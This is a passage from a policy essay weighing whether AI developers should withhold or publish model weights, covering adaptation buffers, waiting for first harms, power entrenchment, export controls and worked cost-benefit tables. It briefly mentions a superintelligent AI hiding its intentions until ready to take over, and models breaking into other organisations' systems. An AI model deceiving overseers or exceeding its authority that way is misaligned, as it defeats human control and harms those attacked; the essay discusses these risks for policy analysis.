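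In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner explained why a short delay may be worthwhile even though an indefinite one is not. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reproducing any given capability falls quickly. Within a couple of years, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a laptop's gaming chip. A government that tried to keep a fixed capability, such as help with making smallpox, away from everyone would have to watch more and more people and would still fail. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until the authorities had to monitor anyone with a large plot of land.

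Toner's "adaptation buffer" is the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its general availability. During that time, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They could train power grid operators, build new cyber defences with the best models, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many strains. Most of these measures don't require wide access to the new model. Keeping frontier models private for a time lengthens the buffer, as does forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier.

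An invented example shows how much the benefit of withholding a model depends on using the time to prepare. Suppose preparation takes 12 months and then prevents nine-tenths of the harm from a capability. If nobody prepares before publication, and work starts only when people notice the attacks three months later, the full harm continues for 15 months.

| | Remaining benefit, B | Loss if the capability is there, L | Tolerated probability, B/L |
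|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now, prepare after the first attacks | 6 | 195 | 3.1% |
| Wait 12 months and prepare, then publish | 4.8 | 48 | 10% |
| Wait 12 months without preparing, then publish | 4.8 | 183 | 2.6% |

A year of preparation makes the standard about three times looser, while an idle year makes it slightly stricter because it uses up benefits without reducing the monthly harm.

Reaching 10% is harder when tests have missed a capability. Broad measures such as better ventilation or faster patching would still protect against it, but nobody would train grid operators for an attack they had no reason to expect. More thorough tests make it less likely that a developer unknowingly publishes a dangerous model, and when they find something, society can start preparing.

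Toner admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast, and that new techniques could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Better scaffolding, for example, greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's benchmark score. A similar jump would make open weights from two years ago more dangerous, and withholding new models could not restore the buffer. Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that humans had lost control of.

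### Waiting for the first harms

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, Scott Alexander doubted that societies will prepare in advance. He argued that the public hates making sacrifices to prevent a disaster but readily accepts them after a first small one, which he calls a foreshock. He concluded that campaigners should press for early action only where waiting for the foreshock would be too late. He thinks this is true of a takeover by superintelligent AI, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to act, but not of misuse of open weights.

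Alexander expects hacking to cause billions of dollars in damage and lead to a ban on open weights long before it stops the internet from working. He finds bioterrorism more frightening but notes that past attackers have mostly been incompetent, and that the median death toll in the non-state incidents Wikipedia lists is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so governments would step in once an AI-assisted attack had killed two people instead of one. He would not restrict open weights until then, partly because they let people own their AI instead of depending on a company.

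Alexander's strongest counterargument to his own position is that biological attacks are rare and AI progress is fast, so there may be no small attack before a large one becomes possible. If deadliness doubled every two months, attacks would go from twice to a thousand times as deadly in about nine doublings, or 18 months. If AI-assisted attempts came once every two years on average, the chance of none in those 18 months would be about 47%. Alexander replies that AI would make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking would alarm governments anyway. But that alarm may lead to measures that do little about biological attacks.

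Even when a warning comes in time, a government that responds by banning open weights can stop new releases but not the use of models people already have. Attackers will keep at least the abilities they get from the most dangerous model published before the ban, and better tools may add to them. Suppose the first attack comes when AI has doubled an attacker's effectiveness, and the government takes a year to impose a ban that works.

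| Time for open models to double attackers' effectiveness | Level already public when the ban takes effect |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 8 times |
| 3 months | 32 times |
| 2 months | 128 times |
| 1 month | about 8,000 times |

Society might be able to live with what is already public if the pace is the slowest, but at the fastest pace the ban comes after the thousandfold level that Alexander expects it to prevent. A single release can also skip several doublings, particularly if testers missed what the model could do. Reacting after the first harms would work better for hosted models, because their providers can withdraw them, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

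The autumn of 2026 offers an early but ambiguous test. In November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, citing research released in October by the security company CrowdStrike. Also in October, China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, with possible limits on "world-leading" language models. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' hacking skills.

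These steps fit Alexander's prediction that restrictions follow modest harms. But the timing does not show that the attacks caused them, and an analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson thinks Beijing wants to control a strategic asset. The attackers may also have used DeepSeek's hosted service, in which case the attacks did not depend on the published weights. The American response was weaker. After a summer in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord and President Trump rejected new federal rules, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). Australia planned to make companies report such incidents.

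The restrictions apply only to new models. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed cyber material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the precautions. The reduction is modest and does not affect copies of the original Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at certain chokepoints.

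The attack software ARTEX shows how little a withdrawal can achieve. ARTEX connects a language model to hacking tools, and one China-linked group used it, mainly with DeepSeek, against more than 200 organisations in under two weeks. Its developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* (iTnews) reported that copies were still circulating, including a commercial edition. ARTEX is ordinary software rather than model weights, but a publisher who withdraws weights after the first harms faces the same difficulty.

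Alexander's argument is mainly about whether campaigners should use their influence to seek a ban. A developer can search harder for missed capabilities without any new law, and doing so strengthens the case for leaving its weights unregulated until something goes wrong.

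## Whether prolonged withholding entrenches power

Alexander would leave open weights unregulated for now, partly because they let people own their AI instead of depending on a company. Other critics have developed this point into an objection to premise 5. A developer that withholds weights can still publish them later, but while it waits, it earns revenue, collects data, acquires customers who find it hard to leave, and gains influence over the officials who write the rules. If publishing the weights later would not undo these advantages, withholding them has irreversible drawbacks too.

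### The case against concentration

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter from the industry published in July 2026, makes this objection. Microsoft shepherded the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). It had 25 signatories on its first day and more than 270 by 3 August. The signatories argue that concentrating advanced AI behind a few closed models creates "single points of failure", weakens competition and leaves critical technology with a few providers. They also say that customers want assurance that they will not be locked into one provider or lose the knowledge they build up while using its models.

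Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, went further that August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He considers the most dangerous scenario to be leading laboratories training powerful models and "keeping them for themselves". He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. Zuckerberg wants many people and companies to have capable AI so that they can check one another, as they do in a market or a democracy.

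The lawyer example supports wide access, which a hosted service can also provide. Under much of Zuckerberg's own plan, Meta would run agents for billions of people, and he promises to publish only "some" models. But the provider of a hosted AI lawyer has the power to refuse a case, raise the price or close the service. An objection to hosting, as opposed to secrecy, has to rest on that power.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more concerned with fragility. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) criticises "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, including bans on open weights. They argue that such policies reduce competition, and that when many products depend on one model, attackers can exploit a flaw in it everywhere at once. They compare this to the worms that spread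 through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when most computers ran it. A society that relies on keeping AI scarce may also neglect the defences it will need when a model leaks.

The Windows comparison is about many people using the same system, which can also happen with a popular open-weight model. By August 2025 developers had shared more than 160,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Many of these probably inherited the original's weaknesses, and nobody can repair them all at once. Closed models have a different single point of failure, because one decision can cut off every customer. In June 2026 a government order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. The Next Web called the order the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

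Most of the companies in this dispute stand to gain from the position they take. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*, an opinion article by the policy adviser Subimal Bhattacharjee, points out that people who download a model still need chips to run it, and Nvidia makes most of them. Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving weights away costs it little and undercuts rivals that charge for access, whereas closed developers would be giving away their product. Anthropic's refusal to sign made it the industry's most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and Amodei rejected the accusation that the company was protecting its business. Google and OpenAI signed, although they keep the weights of their best models private. Narayanan and Kapoor have no model to sell, but Kapoor is a senior fellow at Mozilla, one of the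 signatories.

Meta's record is the least consistent. Griffin and Wagner report in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* that, over the year before the essay, Meta had started to prioritise models it could keep proprietary and charge for. On the day of the essay, it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model distilled from its larger Muse Spark 1.2 (Financial Express, *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC*). Zuckerberg also asked for looser rules on distillation and training data, which would help Meta catch up with the leading laboratories.

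### What accumulates while a developer waits

The simplest way withholding could entrench power is through revenue. A company that sells access to the best model can spend the proceeds on training the next one. *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics* notes that such a company can also use its control of the model and the products around it to shape standards and make customers more dependent. Publishing the weights would let other companies offer the same model, and its price would fall. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies which found that open models cost 70–90% less to use than equally capable closed ones. But the developer would keep the money it had already earned and any data centres and staff it had paid for.

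How much withholding a model entrenches its developer's power depends on how long the developer's lead lasts. Zuckerberg calls even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable" because customers want the most advanced model, but he says in the same essay that competitors copy innovations within months. If both claims are right, a leader earns a great deal but has to win its position again with each new model. This makes the industry expensive to enter, but it is weaker evidence that any one company's position is becoming permanent.

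A hosted service also shows its provider how people use the model. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta's policies allowed it to train on nearly every interaction people had with its AI service, although it had recently added an incognito mode. Publishing a model's weights shares what the model learned from such data, but the company keeps the records and collects more through its own app. Meta publishes some weights and still has this advantage. Publication still helps customers who want to stop supplying data, because they can run the model themselves.

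Publishing a model's weights should reduce customer dependence more than other forms of entrenched power. A business that has built its work around one hosted model could switch to a copy run by another company, or run one itself, without rebuilding around a different model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that anyone can build specialised software around open weights, while the provider of a closed system can build only a limited number of such products. A business that switched would still lose anything else its provider had supplied. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*, leading providers' competitive advantage increasingly lies in deployment infrastructure, safety tools and compliance systems for large businesses.

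Releasing a model does least to reduce political influence, because rules written to suit large companies stay in force afterward. In August 2026, major AI companies met US officials while smaller laboratories complained that Washington was keeping its AI rulebook private (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). This suggests that size brings access to government, but not that withholding weights does. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta are also influential, and they used that influence to campaign for open weights. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly leaves out open models, so policy does not clearly favor closed developers.

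Zuckerberg also describes a mechanism that could entrench a leader much more firmly. An AI system that improved itself might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. A laboratory with a small part of the world's computing power could then have more effective computing power than everyone else combined, and publishing an older model would do almost nothing to restore the balance. This gives critics a reason to want early publication, but early publication would also give the same starting point to anyone with enough computers. Zuckerberg's main remedy, which does not rely on open weights, is for Meta, other frontier laboratories and cloud companies to build enough computing capacity to keep up while reserving most of it for tasks people choose.

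### How easily customers switch

If customers were already tied to closed providers, they would be slow to move when a better or cheaper alternative appeared. Björkegren cites a study by Demirer and colleagues (2025) that found that the market shares of open and closed models in one marketplace rise and fall with their relative price and capability. The study also found that, since 2023, open-weight models and the companies making them have grown in number faster than closed models and their makers. This is evidence of competition, though customers of a marketplace that offers many models side by side can probably switch more easily than a bank or hospital can.

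Large companies may be more attached to hosted services. NDTV reports that enterprise use of open models has fallen because big customers pay extra for support, managed services and the best performance. Many large companies now send routine work to cheap open models and difficult tasks to a closed one, which keeps an alternative available. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, claimed in January that 80% of startups build on open models, but his company sells chips to them. Open models featured in 44% of the research papers that used a single model family in 2026.

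To gauge what investors expect, Björkegren also studied 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025. He found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones. Investors may expect the gains from open models to go to different people than the gains from closed ones, but Björkegren lists other explanations. Open models might lead more companies to borrow for their own AI projects, or the release dates might have coincided with unrelated market movements. His results are too weak to show that closed releases concentrate wealth.

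If strong open models were available and other developers caught up with the leaders quickly, countries would also have less reason to fear being left behind. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes a possible "third stack" for middle powers, built on open models and varied hardware, as an alternative to American and Chinese systems. It would work only if those countries agreed on standards for buying AI and pooled their purchasing power. Open weights let these countries start without training a frontier model, but they still need chips, data centres and engineers.

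### Dependence on an open publisher

Open weights can also create dependence. Since 2025 the strongest open-weight models have consistently come from Chinese laboratories, according to the Atlantic Council, and in July 2026 President Xi Jinping presented China as a provider of AI to the world. American companies use these models too, which is why officials in Washington considered a ban and why Hugging Face could turn to GLM-5.2 when other models refused its requests. Download counts do not measure how many of these users would struggle to replace the models.

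*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares this with China's earlier success in telecommunications. State credit helped Huawei sell network equipment at prices its competitors could not match, and buyers then found it expensive to remove. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, but the approved costs grew to $4.98 billion, and the work was still unfinished six years later. Ethiopia borrowed $1.5 billion from China for a telephone network, and mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but the country later had to split a contract between two Chinese suppliers to regain some bargaining power.

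Model weights are much easier to replace than radio masts. Sharma calls the dependence on Chinese models "shallow" so far, since a ministry could move to an American model within a few months. Congress gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. The order doesn't prove the removal was easy, but a 30-day deadline would be unrealistic for rebuilding a telephone network.

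Sharma expects the dependence to deepen through the products around the weights. Alibaba's free Qwen models bring customers to its cloud business. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement, and Moonshot's revenue from paid access reportedly tripled after it released the weights. Users also come to rely on the publisher's next model. Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship that autumn, which shows that a publisher can stop supplying new weights even while earlier copies remain in use.

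These cases weaken the claim that publication prevents entrenchment, but they do not justify withholding. Someone who depends on an open model can keep using the version they have, whereas a customer of a hosted service can lose access even to the version they already use.

### What publication leaves concentrated

Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), in *Open (for Business)*, dispute the assumption that open AI spreads power as open-source software did. A volunteer can improve ordinary software on a cheap computer, but developing large AI systems requires "specialized and costly resources" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2023). A few large technology companies control much of the computing power and data, and the routes to customers. In the later version, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, they write that powerful companies and others use claims about openness to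 shape policy, whether they present openness as good for democracy or bad for safety.

This is a strong reply to the letter's suggestion that open weights spread power, especially since several of the letter's signatories own the data centres where people run open models. Widder and colleagues argue that releasing weights addresses only part of the problem. But they do not show that concentration is harmless or that open weights do nothing to reduce it. A university that can't train a frontier model can still run one, and a cloud company can host a model it did not build.

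Zuckerberg's essay contains a similar point, though he does not draw this conclusion from it. He expects the police and the military to stay ahead of criminals because their greater computing power will let them get more intelligence from the same models. A repressive government would have the same advantage over its critics. Even if both sides had identical weights, the government would be much stronger, since it has more computers and already controls the police. Publishing a powerful model could therefore entrench such a government further.

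Amodei, who wants testing rather than a ban, is most worried about authoritarian governments building stronger AI than the United States. He thinks releasing weights is irrelevant to this, because a government could train its most dangerous model in secret. His point is persuasive for a country that can build its own frontier models. A less capable government gains more from weights it can download and adapt, and the original developer can't cut it off. For instance, the probable consultant to Mali's intelligence service used Claude to design a platform that kept running on other models after Anthropic's ban.

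Governments may also gain power by restricting open weights. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that officials would need increasingly intrusive rules to keep a capability scarce, because adversaries can match the frontier within months. Officials might eventually control which models and research people may publish. In their historical examples, American restrictions on encryption software gave way to court rulings and policy changes, but the government surveillance that expanded after terrorists began using dynamite lasted longer. Their worry is about legal controls, and a developer that chooses to run more tests does not give the state any new power.

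### Remedies besides publication

A developer, or a government worried about the developer's power, can deal with each of the developer's advantages separately. Competition authorities can stop a company from buying its rivals or tying its model to its other products. Independent auditors can check whether it refuses customers unfairly. Developers can give outside researchers supervised access to a model, and governments can pay for computing centres that smaller companies share. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, accuses Zuckerberg of offering a false choice between control by an elite and distribution by Meta, when liability rules, privacy law and public research are also available.

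Supporters of open weights propose some of these remedies. The letter calls for governments to give startups and researchers more access to computing power and to fund shared datasets and testing tools. Zuckerberg has given Meta's independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria and review each release against them, though he admits that Meta remains controlled by its founder. None of these measures requires publishing the weights of the most capable models, and governments can later change a remedy they find too strict.

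The weakness of later remedies is that someone has to impose them, often against companies with money and good lawyers. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that the US government has invested little in the ordinary work of reducing AI risks, and it may prove no better at restraining AI companies. The removal of Huawei equipment shows that a late correction can also be expensive. Critics are right not to count a remedy that is never put into practice. By the same standard, they should not assume that publishing a model's weights will produce competition if nobody else can afford to build on them.

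### Who has to prove what

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that withholding the best models because of uncertain risks would create "digital feudalism", in which workers and small businesses rent essential tools from a few companies. The article would therefore put the burden of proof on governments, which should allow powerful open models by default and restrict one only if they have reasonably confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. The author treats confidence in a risk estimate as part of the risk, along with probability and severity.

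This is a sensible principle for a government that wants to restrict what people may do. Narayanan and Kapoor further support it by arguing that a democratic state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people reject. But the irreversibility argument also applies to a developer's decision about its own model, and a company violates nobody's rights by testing for three more months.

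The two positions conflict most when the evidence is inconclusive, which is normal for missed capabilities. In the invented example, a 2% chance of a missed capability makes the expected loss from open release 12 units, twice the benefit, yet a regulator could not confidently say that the model was dangerous. A rule that required danger to be more likely than not would allow a model with a 50% chance of a missed capability and an expected loss of 300 units. Testers can rarely supply confident evidence of a danger they have failed to find, so a rule that demands it would allow the release of nearly every model with a missed danger.

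Low confidence is a better reason for more testing than for either release or a permanent ban. Suppose testers cannot tell whether the chance of a missed capability is 0.2% or 3.8%, and think each equally likely. The average is 2%, so publishing at once has an expected value of −6 units, the same as if they were sure of 2%. If three months of testing would settle which figure is right, the developer would publish only if it were 0.2%, and could expect to gain about 2.3 units.

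The AI Frontiers essay accepts much of this. It suggests that governments could, if necessary, require developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with public testing bodies, and document a considered decision. This is close to the mandatory testing that Amodei wants. The remaining disagreement is over what to do when the tests find nothing but doubts persist.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the calculation itself. They argue that estimates of AI risk are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude, and that nobody can reliably measure the benefits lost through restrictions. This is a serious problem for anyone who claims to know that the chance of a missed capability is 2%, and equally serious for claims about the harm from entrenchment, which nobody has an agreed way to measure. The arithmetic can still show how large that harm would have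 to be to outweigh the risk of release.

### Delay and permanent withholding

Stricter evidence takes time to produce, but the developer can release the model once the evidence is ready. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 and released it on 5 August. Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. Delays of this length give a company little time to become entrenched.

A delay can also lead to longer withholding. In 2025 Meta postponed Llama Behemoth, its largest open model, and suggested that it might keep its most capable future models private, citing safety concerns. By August 2026 the Llama family appeared to be heading for retirement, though it is hard to tell how much of this was due to caution and how much to business reasons. Meta then resumed publishing weights. It could reverse its decision to withhold, but doing so did not help developers who had wanted Behemoth in 2025.

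Critics' case is strongest against a standard that no developer can ever meet. Tests may never rule out a capability, so requiring near certainty could keep the weights private indefinitely. A standard that tolerates a stated probability that the capability exists avoids this in principle, but only if more work can bring the estimate below the limit.

Temporary delays can produce a permanent gap. If developers hold back every new model for nine months, each one eventually becomes public, but the public is always nine months behind. This entrenches a company only if its lead in one generation helps it win the next. Measured lags of four to seven months suggest rivals have so far kept closing the gap.

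### How large the cost of entrenchment would have to be

In the example, the benefits of publishing are 6 units of ordinary benefits plus any harm from entrenchment that it prevents. A missed capability would cause a loss of 600 units, so raising the tolerated probability of one from 1% to 10% requires total benefits of 60 units. Publishing would therefore have to prevent 54 units of harm from entrenchment, nine times the ordinary benefits.

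| Entrenchment cost that publication avoids | Total benefit, B | Tolerated probability, open weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1% |
| 6 | 12 | 2% |
| 24 | 30 | 5% |
| 54 | 60 | 10% |
| 174 | 180 | 30% |

The harm from entrenchment counts in favour of publishing only to the extent that publishing would remove it. If the company kept its data, data centres and political influence, and publishing removed a third of the harm, the total harm from entrenchment would have to be 162 units to justify publishing. Any power that the weights give to repressive governments further reduces the net benefit of publishing. The threshold is slightly higher if the alternative is hosting, because at a 10% chance of a missed capability, publishing causes 58 units more expected loss than hosting.

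A loss of 54 units may be worth accepting if the danger it reduces is great enough. If a permanent monopoly over advanced AI would do 10,000 units of harm, publishing one model would have to make that monopoly at least 0.54 percentage points less likely to offset that loss. That would be a large effect for one release in a market with several strong competitors, but it would be more plausible if a single laboratory were about to pull far ahead.

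Critics can also fairly say that an industry-wide habit of withholding models might entrench power even if no single withheld model would. Defenders reason the same way when they reply to the objection about marginal risk. In the earlier case of two companies with a 5% chance of the same missed capability, a rule that stopped both from publishing prevented 30 units of expected harm and gave up at most 12 units of benefit. If it gave up all 12, the rule would do more harm than good if it also entrenched the two companies and this caused more than 18 units of harm.

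How long a developer should keep testing depends on when the harm from entrenchment occurs. The next table returns to the model in which the chance of a missed capability starts at 2% and halves with every three months of testing. It assumes that 54 units of harm from entrenchment would build up over 60 months, and that publication stops further harm but does not undo the harm already done. In the third column, the harm builds up evenly, at 0.9 units a month. In the fourth, it grows with the square of time, so only about 2 units have built up after a year.

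| Months of testing before publication | Net value without entrenchment | Net value, cost builds up evenly | Net value, cost speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 51.3 | 53.9 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 51.3 | 56.2 |
| 9 | 3.8 | 49.7 | 56.6 |
| 12 | 4.2 | 47.4 | 56.0 |
| 15 | 4.2 | 44.7 | 54.8 |

If the cost of entrenchment builds up evenly, it moves the best time to publish from 12–15 months to 3–6 months. If the cost accelerates, the best time is about nine months. Critics who argue that power becomes harder to undo the longer it lasts are therefore describing a cost that comes mostly from long delays. But the table counts from zero for each model. If a company's lead carries over from one model to the next, the cost may already be growing quickly when testing of the new model begins, which strengthens the case for a short wait.

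The objection can determine whether the developer should publish once testing stops producing new information. If testing cannot bring the chance of a missed capability below 1%, the ordinary benefits alone do not justify publishing. But if permanent withholding would do anywhere near 54 units of harm, the developer should publish despite the remaining doubt.

Critics cannot simply add this objection to the one about rivals, because a rival's release would also break the developer's hold on the market. If a rival publishes an equally dangerous model at month 6, the loss attributable to the developer falls to 60 units. Dividing 60 units of benefit by that loss would give a tolerated probability of 100%, but the benefit shrinks too. If the harm from entrenchment builds up evenly, publishing prevents only 5.4 units of it, and the tolerated probability is 19%. If the harm speeds up, publishing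 prevents about 0.5 units and the tolerated probability is 11%, barely above the 10% that the rival's release produces by itself.
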